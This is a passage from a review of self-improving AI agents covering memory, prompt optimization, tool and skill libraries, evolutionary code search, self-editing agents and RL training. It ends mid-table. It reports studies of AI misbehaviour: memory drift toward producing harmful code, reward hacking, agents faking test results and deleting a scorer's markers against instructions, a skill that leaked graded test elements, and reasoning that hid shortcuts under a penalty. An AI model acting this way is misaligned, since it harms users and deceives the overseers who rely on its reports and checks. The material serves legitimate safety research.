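Prompts written for one model can also be reused with another, which is generally not possible with weight updates. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

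### Learning how to improve

In all these methods, people wrote the instructions for drawing lessons from experience. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-TTL*, optimize those instructions too. Their agent attempts the same task several times. After attempt $k$, a second model reads the history $\mathcal{H}_k$ of all attempts so far and rewrites the agent's prompt $\rho_k$:

$$\rho_{k+1} \sim f_\phi(\cdot \mid \rho_k, \mathcal{H}_k).$$

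Here $\phi$ is the second model's own prompt, which contains instructions for learning from the attempts. During training, another model reads a full series of attempts and proposes a new $\phi$. Meta-TTL keeps the proposal if it improves results across a set of validation tasks, after adjusting for how easy each task is to improve on. $\phi$ stays fixed during testing.

The measure of success gives more weight to later attempts. If $J_k$ is the score on attempt $k$ of $K$ and $J_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, a series scores

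$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,J_k}{J_{\max}\sum_{k=1}^{K} k}.$$

An agent that gets 0%, 50% and 100% of the points on three attempts scores 0.67, but it scores 0.33 if the same results come in reverse order.

Meta-TTL scored 0.414 on three text adventure games it had not trained on. The best rival method scored 0.325, the same set-up with an untrained $\phi$ scored 0.286, and an agent that learned nothing between attempts scored 0.228. The gain was smaller on types of website left out of training, where Meta-TTL scored 0.766 and the best rival scored 0.728. Meta-TTL also did well on three other games, but it had trained on those.

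The trained instructions contain advice that would apply to many tasks. For example, when an agent repeats a mistake, the second model is instructed to check whether the earlier guidance was wrong or the agent ignored it. The instructions also recommend recording the conditions under which a finding held, and trying uncertain moves where a failure would lose few points. When Lou and colleagues used GEPA to optimize $\phi$ instead, its prompts contained many facts about the training games. In that experiment, which used a smaller second model, GEPA scored 0.198 on the new games and Meta-TTL's own procedure scored 0.232.

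*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) applies a similar idea to playbooks. It improves both the context and the procedure for building it. It reached higher accuracy than ACE on the training tasks with 4.8 times fewer runs. The contexts it built ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, which suggests that no single length suits every task.

### What a fair test needs

A higher score with memory doesn't prove that an agent has learned anything it can use elsewhere. The test tasks have to be new, or the memory may contain the answers. The agents being compared should have similar token budgets, since judging runs and reading notes also use compute. If the memory keeps growing during the test, researchers should try several task orders, because an early lesson affects every later task. The agent should also beat one without memory that uses the same compute on retries.

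None of the five main studies clearly meets all these requirements:

| Method | New test tasks | Similar token use | Several task orders | Compared with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Yes | Yes, 4% more | No | Yes, on shopping tasks |
| ACE | Yes | No, about twice the input | No | No |
| Memory-as-a-Tool | Yes | No | No | With revision instead |
| GEPA | Yes | No, far fewer runs than GRPO | Not needed | No |
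| Meta-TTL | Partly | No, nearly twice as much | Not needed | Same number of attempts |

GEPA finalizes its prompt before the test, and Meta-TTL starts over on each task, so the order of test tasks should not affect either.

In ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash with memory completed 49.7% of the shopping tasks in one attempt. Without memory, it completed only 42.2%, even though it made five attempts at each task and chose the best one itself. A perfect verifier would have raised its success rate without memory to 52.4%. Memory is therefore the better use of compute when an agent has to judge its own work. With a reliable verifier, five attempts do slightly better but use nearly five times as much compute.

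### Wrong lessons and poor transfer

An agent that judges its own runs will learn from some false verdicts. ReasoningBank's judge was right 72.7% of the time. If it is equally accurate on successes and failures, and the agent completes 40% of its tasks, about 36% of the runs it labels successful are actually failures. Yet when Ouyang and colleagues varied the judge's accuracy between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate hardly changed. One possible reason is that a failed run can still produce sound advice, such as to use a filter.

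ACE was similarly robust to occasional bad lessons. It raised accuracy at labelling items in financial reports from 70.7% to 78.3%. When Zhang and colleagues inserted a harmful lesson at every fifth update, accuracy was still 76.1%. It fell below the starting point, to 66.7%, only when every update was harmful.

Consistently poor feedback is a bigger problem. When ACE learned during the test without the correct answers, accuracy on the same labelling task fell to 67.3%. On AppWorld, ACE gained nearly as much without the answers as with them, because running code shows whether an action worked.

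Lessons also lose value as tasks become less similar. On Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of correct steps in unfamiliar domains from 31.9% to 36.6%. The share of tasks with every step correct rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%. AWM's routines lowered both figures.

### Drift in safety behaviour

Memory can make an agent less safe even if nobody tampers with the memory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B collected strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% and produced working harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

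The change can be sudden. In a simulation of customer service, an agent's behaviour stayed stable for dozens of conversations, until it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. The agent had learned reward hacking from its memory. Testing with a single task order can therefore mislead, since the result may depend heavily on when one such case comes up.

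Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which past ratings favoured a harmful shortcut. In one, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had earned good ratings told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took such shortcuts in more than 60% of cases when given the memory of past ratings, and never without it. Because the researchers designed the memories to mislead, these rates are a poor guide to how often agents take such shortcuts in practice.

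*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with memories of only harmless tasks, using AWM and ReasoningBank. Every model became more likely to carry out harmful requests. With ReasoningBank, GPT-4o's rate of doing so on a web benchmark rose from 37% to 51%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17% to 22%. With extra instructions of the same length in place of the memories, the rates were 38% and 17%, so longer input was not the cause. Retrieving more memories made the problem worse.

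Zhao and colleagues think the memories encourage action because they show how to complete tasks but never when to refuse. But in 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe cases on a household benchmark, depending on the model, the memory mainly fixed formatting errors that had previously stopped the agent from completing the harmful task.

The remedies tested so far help only partly. Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself. The coding agent's refusal rate then recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, and its rate of producing harmful code fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In cases with misleading ratings, unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Zhao and colleagues found that adding memories of refusals reduced harmful behaviour but also made the agents refuse harmless requests. Developers can at least repeat safety tests as the memory grows and restore an earlier copy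 if the results get worse. They would have to test often, given how quickly the customer service agent changed.

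## Agents that write tools and rewrite their own code

A written lesson helps only if the model reads and follows it. An agent can also store what it has learned as code, such as the script in the shop example that finds other copies of an edited condition. With only a note, the model would have to do that search itself every time. The agent can test the script on a known case before saving it. To use it later, the agent needs only its name and a short description in the context. Programs also combine easily, since one function can call another. But a faulty script repeats its mistake on every run, often without an error message.

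### A library of skills

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives an agent that plays the video game Minecraft a library of programs. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's current situation, such as making a stone shovel. The scaffold finds the five stored programs whose descriptions best match the task, and GPT-4 writes a new program that can call them. The game runs the program and returns messages about missing materials or errors in the code. In one case, the model tried to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and the error led it to make a wooden axe instead.

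Another GPT-4 call judges whether the task is complete. If it is, the scaffold stores the program with an embedding of its description. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it moves on to another task.

To test the library, the researchers put the agent in a new world with no possessions and gave it four new tasks, three times each. With the library, the agent needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average, depending on the task. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 rounds but still completed 11 of the 12 runs, so the library mainly saved time. AutoGPT, another agent, completed none of the 12 runs on its own and four with Voyager's library.

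### Making a tool during a task

Voyager collected its programs while exploring. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, had an agent write functions while answering scientific questions, starting with an empty library. For each question, the system works as follows:

1. A model divides the problem into operations, such as converting a temperature to kelvin and then calculating the pressure of a gas.
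2. For each operation, the system looks for a stored function with a similar description. If it finds a close enough match, it uses that function.
3. Otherwise, the model writes a new Python function. The system checks the syntax, runs the function and checks that it makes sense for the subject.
4. The system splits a function that passes into smaller ones, and stores those that are not too similar to functions it already has.
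5. It runs the chosen functions in order and produces an answer. When the library exceeds 500 functions, it deletes rarely used ones.

If a new function fails the checks, the system does not store it and falls back on ordinary reasoning or a program written for that one problem. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly with GPT-3.5-turbo:

| Method | SciBench | SciEval | SciEvo |
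|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 27 | 18 | 33 |
| One program per problem | 31 | 21 | 36 |
| Best rival method with tools | 37 | 24 | 56 |
| Tools made during the task | 45 | 30 | 62 |

Lu and colleagues used the same method to help create SciEvo, which may favour the method on that benchmark, so SciBench and SciEval provide better evidence. The agent reused 89% of its functions at least once and 21% at least ten times on SciBench, but only 48% and 5% on SciEval. The method also takes more time and computation than choosing from existing tools, and a current model may gain less from it than GPT-3.5-turbo did, because it can write many of these functions correctly whenever it needs them.

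Functions built for one subject can also help in a related one. A library built for materials science raised accuracy on chemistry questions from 53.5% to 56.1%, and letting the agent add new functions raised it to 59.5%.

### Skills written by people and by models

Many current agents use "skills", which are folders containing a file of instructions and sometimes scripts or reference documents. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much skills help on 87 program-checked tasks in eight fields. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

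For three of these combinations, the researchers also tested skills that the model had written for itself. In one session, an agent read the task and wrote skills without solving it. A new session then attempted the task with only those skills. The table gives pass rates in percent:

| Agent | No skills | Model's own skills | People's skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
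| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Skills that the model wrote itself made every agent worse. A small audit of trajectories found several causes. In Codex and Gemini CLI, agents often never opened the skills. In Claude Code, writing them sometimes took up effort that the task needed. When agents did use the skills, they could adopt a mistake that was written with confidence. In one task, the agent wrote in a skill that a 3D scan used millimetres, and its answer for the object's mass was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Li and colleagues later changed that task's test to accept millimetres too, but the agent had still followed the skill without checking it.

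The largest success in the audit was a form of cheating. The model wrote its skill in the same environment that would be graded, and the skill listed the exact page elements the tests would check.

The comparison exaggerates how much skills written by people help in ordinary use, because the researchers chose above-average skills and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) also reports that the benefit fell substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load and irrelevant skills were mixed in.

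The negative result for model-written skills is also limited in scope. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the model wrote each skill for a single task and used it immediately, so SkillsBench did not test whether models can build a library for later tasks. The model also wrote its skills before attempting the task, whereas Voyager stored a program only after it had worked. *Skill∞* (2026) started from a generic skill and optimized it automatically. On SkillsBench, its skills scored 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills the model wrote without this process. Models can therefore produce useful skills, though testing only their first drafts can miss this.

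### Evolutionary program search

A model can also improve one program over hundreds or thousands of versions. Evolutionary program search does this with a population of stored programs and a scorer, which is a verifier that gives each program a number:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and the scorer.
2. The software picks a parent from the population, usually favouring high scores, and often a few other programs as inspiration.
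3. A model reads them and proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The scorer runs the edited program.
5. If the program works and scores well enough, the software stores it with its score. The search then returns to step 2.

Keeping several programs instead of only the best one preserves ideas that may lead to something better. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two common ways to do this. In an island model, separate populations develop side by side and occasionally exchange programs. MAP-Elites sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best one of each type, so a short program competes only with other short ones.

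The idea of a program that modifies itself is older than language models. In the 1980s, a program called EURISKO changed and tested its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that it relied heavily on its user to discard unproductive ones. With an automatic scorer, the user no longer has to do this.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) combined this kind of search with the company's Gemini models. One of its best-known results concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices, and a method discovered in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. If a method needs $r$ multiplications for 4×4 matrices, applying it repeatedly to blocks of a larger $N \times N$ matrix takes a number of steps that grows as

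$$N^{\log_4 r}.$$

Reducing $r$ from 49 to 48 lowers the exponent from about 2.807 to 2.792. Of the 54 matrix sizes tested, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 and improved on it for 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The aim was to use as few multiplications as possible, and a computer can check exactly whether a method gives the right product. A later paper, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), applied AlphaEvolve to the theoretical limit on this exponent. Mathematicians had already lowered that limit to about 2.37, with methods that are impractical for actual matrices.

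*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) also describes uses of AlphaEvolve in data-centre scheduling and circuit design. People still have to decide what to score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions.

### Search without a large population

Several open-source systems now use similar methods. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. But results like these don't show how much the population contributes, because a strong model with a good scorer might do as well with a simpler search.

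Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, tested this with equal budgets on 40 programming contest problems that have no known perfect solution. Each search had 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6, worth about $4. It could score its programs on five public test cases, and hidden cases determined the final result:

| Search | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|
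| Independent programs, best one chosen | 96 | 1,426 |
| Evolution with a population (ShinkaEvolve) | 27 | 1,402 |
| One long series of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| Many short series of revisions | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |

Each of the many short series started from the problem statement and ran for six rounds. FlashEvolve, the researchers' own method, instead started most new series from the best program so far and stopped series that no longer improved, but this brought no clear gain. In a separate comparison, OpenEvolve, another population-based system, scored about 200 points below both methods.

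ShinkaEvolve used about 22,000 tokens for each program it tested, twice as many as the short series of revisions used, partly because stored programs filled almost half of each prompt. With twice the budget, it tested 47 programs but still scored 108 points below what FlashEvolve scored with the original budget, so it also gained less from each program.

The researchers used their own adaptations of ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. ShinkaEvolve was still improving when its larger budget ran out, so a population may be more useful in much longer searches. On this evidence, though, simple revision with test results is the better choice for a budget of a few dollars.

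### Searches that stay with one idea

In long searches, agents often keep refining an idea they chose early. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of an agent on the same research task. The runs stopped improving at scores ranging from 68 to 100, and more computation did not close the gaps.

The researchers had a model judge which of the agents' solutions used similar approaches, then made a map from those judgments. Each run's solutions mostly stayed in one small region, which the researchers call an idea basin. The map correctly predicted 85% of judgments that had not been used to make it, so it captured real similarities, at least by the model's judgment.

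Fork-and-flush tries to move an agent out of its basin without discarding its work:

1. Four agents start from nothing, each with about 6% of the total budget. The one with the highest score continues alone.
2. When the search has used a third of the budget, the scaffold makes four copies of the agent's files. A new agent starts on each copy with an empty conversation and another 6% of the budget.
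3. The best of the four continues alone. The scaffold repeats the fork after two thirds of the budget.

The new agents can see the existing solution but not the reasoning that led to it, so they are freer to try something else. Together, the forks use about 72% of the budget.

On 13 research and engineering tasks, with scores rescaled to make the tasks comparable, fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for one long run and 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs with the same total budget. Fork-and-flush had the highest average on 12 of the tasks, but the gains varied greatly. On one contest problem, the average score rose from 23.7 for a single run to 57.5, while on a layout problem it rose only from 72.6 to 72.8. Rescaling can make such a small difference look large.

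Both parts of the method contributed. On the 11 tasks used for this comparison, a single run averaged 0.45. Clearing the conversation without forking raised the average to 0.55, forking without clearing raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71.

In a packing problem, three of the four new agents stayed close to the old solution. The fourth moved to a different region with its first submission, and the run ended at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. A search that forked only once might have missed this improvement, which is a reason to make several copies.

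Some systems instead prompt the model to change direction. When a search stalls, *SpecEvo* (2026) asks for an algorithm with a different basic design and forbids merely adjusting constants. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a similar prompt led to a different type of algorithm in 86% of cases, compared with 66% when the agent continued from the best program. But restarting this way did not clearly improve the final scores. Those searches cost about $4 each. The fork-and-flush runs cost roughly $60 to $1,000, so they had more time to get stuck and more work worth keeping.

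### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent's scaffold is also a program, so the same kind of search can improve it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang, Hu and colleagues, which tests changes instead of proving them, every member of the population is a complete coding agent. The search repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent agent from the archive.
2. A model reads records of the parent's failures and suggests a change to its scaffold.
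3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the change.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

An agent that is better at programming should also be better at editing itself, so the test score is meant to measure both abilities. An agent with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children has a chance of selection proportional to

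$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours those that the search has rarely tried to improve. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the search is more than twice as likely to pick it.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights stayed fixed. The agents gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and began to produce several possible fixes and choose among them.

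Two further experiments removed parts of the design. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so improved agents could not use their new abilities to improve the next ones, and the best score on SWE-bench was 39%. In the other, the search always edited the latest agent instead of choosing from the archive, and the best score was only 23%. The archive therefore mattered more than having improved agents do the editing, although these searches are expensive and each result may depend partly on luck.

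Choosing the highest-scoring agent also inflates the result somewhat through luck. If 80 agents each had a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, the best would score almost 59% on average. This effect is too small to explain the whole rise from 20% to 50%, and the improved scaffold also outperformed the original with other models. The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent scored 19%. With o3-mini, the improved agent scored 33% and the starting agent scored 23%.

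Some agents in the search also claimed to have run tests when they had not, and made up the results. The researchers then set up another search to reduce such false claims. Its scorer detected them using markers that the scaffold printed around real tool calls. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers, despite instructions not to. Agents that can edit their own code should therefore not be able to change the scorer or the records it relies on.

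### Scores and descendants

An agent's current score may be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. One change might help the agent solve a few more tasks by adding a special rule that makes the code harder to extend. Another might give the agent a better editor but lower its score until a later version fixes a small fault. A search that favours high scores will tend to choose the agent with the first change, even if the agent with the second would have better descendants.

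Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore judge an agent by its whole family. Let $C(a)$ contain agent $a$ and all its descendants. If agent $b$ has solved $s_b$ tasks and failed $f_b$, the family's estimated value is

$$\frac{\sum_{b \in C(a)} s_b}{\sum_{b \in C(a)} (s_b+f_b)}.$$

Suppose one agent solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 8 of 20 each. A second agent solves only 10, but its two children solve 13 each. Counting each agent together with its children, the first family's success rate is 28 out of 60 (47%) and the second's is 36 out of 60 (60%). The search will usually extend the second family, but it includes some randomness so that it also explores families with few results.

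On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 34, the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 32, and the starting agent solved 24. The two-task difference between the machines could easily be chance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had a clearer advantage in computation, using about 517 processor hours compared with about 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's family estimate judges an agent partly by its descendants' scores. This is still a weakness when a promising agent has no descendants yet, because the estimate then rests only on the agent's own score.

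### Gains over a well-built scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% began with a very simple agent, and its best agent was about as good as the strongest open-source agent that people had designed at the time. In a larger run with GPT-5 mini, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4% on 500 SWE-bench tasks, which the search had also used to choose its agents. A scaffold written by people scored 59.8% with the same model, only 1.6 points lower.

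In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a system called AIDE² rewrite a research agent's code for eight days without human help. AIDE² found seven successive improvements, including a new search strategy and better ways to compress and manage the agent's context.

Xu and colleagues collected results for these agents on ten programming contest problems. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $5 per problem, the starting agent scored 1,536, a human-engineered agent 1,511, and the final AIDE² agent 1,790. Their own short series of revisions scored 1,566 with the same model and a similar limit, so a weak starting point does not easily explain AIDE²'s lead. But the $5 limit excludes the cost of having a stronger model carry out the 85 rounds of rewriting. That cost is worth paying only if the improved agent then works on enough problems.

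The scorer determines what such a search improves, though other behaviour can change too. In AIDE², reward hacking on a separate set of tasks fell from 55% to 32%, although reducing it was not a goal of the search. The human-engineered agent reward-hacked 39% of the time on the same tasks.

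## Training the model on the agent's own experience

What an agent learns by training its model takes up no room in the context, unlike notes and tools. In each round of training, the agent attempts many tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and the model trains on the results.

### Imitating successes

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) was an early version of this cycle for written reasoning. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, wrote out its reasoning and an answer to each question, and the researchers kept the reasoning that led to right answers. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the right answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. They trained the original model on both sets of reasoning, then repeated the cycle using the newly trained model to write the next round. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with a few worked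 examples, 60.0% after training on answers alone, and 72.5% with STaR. Without the hints, STaR scored 68.8%.

The filter checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer becomes training data. Imitation also makes poor use of failures, because it doesn't show the model what to avoid.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

Reinforcement learning can use both. In GRPO, the method that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, the model makes a group of $G$ attempts at one task. Each attempt gets a reward $R_i$, and its advantage is

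$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of every token it wrote in the failed ones, with a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities.

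When all eight attempts at a task get the same reward, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from that task. If the model's success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$, which is under 1% for a task it solves half the time but 92% for a task it solves once in a hundred attempts. Most of the computation spent on hard tasks is therefore wasted, which matters a great deal if each attempt is an hour-long agent run.

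### Deciding which step earned the reward

An agent may take hundreds of actions and receive a single reward at the end. Basic GRPO gives all of those actions the same advantage. In the shop example, a successful run might include ten pointless file reads and the one search that found `invoice.py`, and training would reinforce all eleven. Averaging over many runs partly corrects this, because pointless reads are about as common in failed runs as in successful ones, while the useful search is more common in successful ones. Longer trajectories need more runs to average out the noise.

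A more precise method estimates the chance of success before and after each step and credits the step with the difference:

$$\hat{A}_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the chance of success from state $s$. *VinePPO* (2024) estimated it for mathematical reasoning by having the model finish the solution several times from each intermediate point. If the shop agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs started before the search and 8 of 10 started after it, the search gets a credit of 0.5. This takes a lot of time and compute for agents, because the scaffold has to restore the files as they were at each starting point and then carry out all the extra runs.

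*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra runs by finding states that several attempts share, such as the same page of a shopping site, and comparing what the agent did next. The method beat GRPO by more than 12 points on a text-based household game and more than 9 on a simulated shop. Identical states are common in such environments but probably rare in software repair, where two agents are soon working with different files.

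Developers can also reward intermediate progress, as Sun and colleagues did by penalizing long work outside a branch. But an agent may learn to collect the intermediate rewards without finishing the task.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

The reward also affects how a model describes what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google found this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts in one training run also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

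The 61% refers to how often the reasoning contained words associated with reward hacking. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, according to Google's safety documentation, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). So the model mentioned shortcuts less while apparently taking more of them. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

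This run was small and not part of any released model, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. But developers rely on written reasoning to catch cheating, and the penalty made that reasoning less useful for this without reducing the cheating. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Problems the model sets itself

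Training needs a steady supply of tasks at the right difficulty, and a model can write them itself. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes and solves programming puzzles. A puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. Software runs the program to check the answer. If the solver's average success rate on a puzzle is $\bar{s}$, the proposer's reward is

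$$r = \begin{cases} 1-\bar{s} & \text{if } 0 < \bar{s} < 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The reward is zero for puzzles that the solver always or never solves, and otherwise increases with difficulty. Without human-written training problems, a 7-billion-weight coding model gained an average of 10.2 points across programming and mathematics tests. The gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-weight model and 13.2 points for a 14-billion-weight model.

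*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to mathematical questions that no program checks. One copy of the model writes questions and another answers each of them several times. The most common answer serves as the answer key. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the attempts agrees with it, the question writer's reward is highest at one half:

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

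This method raised a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model's mathematics score by about 6.5 points. However, the questions got harder each round and the votes became less reliable. The share of correct answer keys fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, and the models got worse with further rounds. The reward is also the same for any question that splits the solver's answers evenly, whether the question is usefully difficult, ambiguous or too hard for the solver.

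Later systems applied the approach to agents. In *Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), an agent plants bugs in real software, with tests that define them, and learns to repair them. The agent gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, although that benchmark uses written bug descriptions, which were absent from its training. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one model writes questions to train a search agent, which matched or beat agents trained on human-written questions.

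Self-set programming tasks avoid R-Zero's main problem, unreliable answer keys, because running the code verifies the answers. Gains can still level off if the proposer keeps producing variations on the same few puzzles, or if the solver lacks knowledge that practice cannot supply. Without an outside check, gains depend on the generation-verification gap and end when the model can no longer recognize its better answers.

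### Brief training during use

A model can also train on the tasks it is currently facing. *TT-SI* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) finds the inputs that the model is unsure about, has the model generate similar examples, and trains it on those before it answers. This raised scores by an average of 5.48 points across several agent benchmarks. In a variant, a stronger model writes the examples. Because the method selects inputs by uncertainty, it would presumably skip those on which the model is confident but wrong.

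*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote as the reward. The model answers a test question many times, and each attempt that matches the most common answer gets a reward of 1. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 without being given any correct answers.

Rewarding the majority answer can also entrench a mistake. Suppose the model always gives one of two answers to a question and picks the right one 40% of the time. The majority is then usually wrong, so most updates reward the wrong answer. Once accuracy has dropped to 30%, a majority vote among nine attempts is wrong about 90% of the time. If accuracy starts at 60% instead, it rises just as quickly. If half of the questions start at 60% and half at 40%, training could leave average accuracy at 50% while making the model give the same answer to a question on every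 attempt. Users could then no longer spot likely errors by checking whether attempts disagree.

Some of TTRL's gain may also have little to do with the votes. In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the same 7-billion-weight model gained 29.1 points on a mathematics benchmark when trained with correct answers, 27.1 with majority votes and 21.4 with random rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. The researchers concluded that training had mostly brought out the Qwen model's existing habit of reasoning in computer code.

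### New abilities or more reliable ones

That result supports the view that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do sometimes. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but with hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them and solved some problems that the trained models never did.

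An invented example shows how both can be true. A model solves each task in one half of a set 40% of the time and each task in the other half 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average single-attempt score rises from about 20% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

However, pass@k can overstate the untrained model's ability, because a few hundred attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer will include some lucky guesses. Some results also do not fit this account. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on a wide range of tasks for more than 2,000 steps, far longer than usual. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original could not solve in any number of attempts, and the gains were largest where the original was weak. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), models that already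 knew a set of invented text operations learned by reinforcement learning to combine two of them, and could then combine more than two. Neither training on single operations nor imitating correct solutions to combined ones produced this ability.

Short training on familiar problems seems mostly to sharpen existing abilities, while longer training can teach a model to combine skills in new ways. This distinction matters less in practice than it sounds. A model that finds a proof once in a thousand attempts is nearly useless except to someone with a proof checker, so training that raises the rate to one in two gives the model a new ability for most purposes.

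### Training a model to propose experiments

Models also help to improve other models. Yang and colleagues describe how a Llama model's ratings of web pages helped select 280 billion training tokens from 1.3 trillion, which clearly improved test scores. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model for the harder task of choosing which experiment to run next.

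In the LM2LM method, one model, the proposer, suggests a change to how a small language model is built or trained. A second model writes the code, and software trains the small model from scratch. If its prediction error on unseen text is $b$ with the standard recipe and $\ell$ with the change, the gain is $b - \ell$.

Using real gains as rewards would be far too expensive. One run with a 486-million-weight model takes about 45 hours on a B200 graphics processor, and a typical reinforcement learning set-up would need 25,600 such runs, costing more than $16 million. LM2LM therefore uses another model, GPT-6 Sol, to predict each gain after reading the results of 100 real experiments. Three times during training, LM2LM ran some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the true results to those GPT-6 Sol reads. This took 200 real runs in all.

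The table compares proposers on new tasks with ordinary language models. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text, and each proposer made four proposals per situation.

| Proposer | Average gain | Best of four | Harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.9 | 11.4 | 70.4% |
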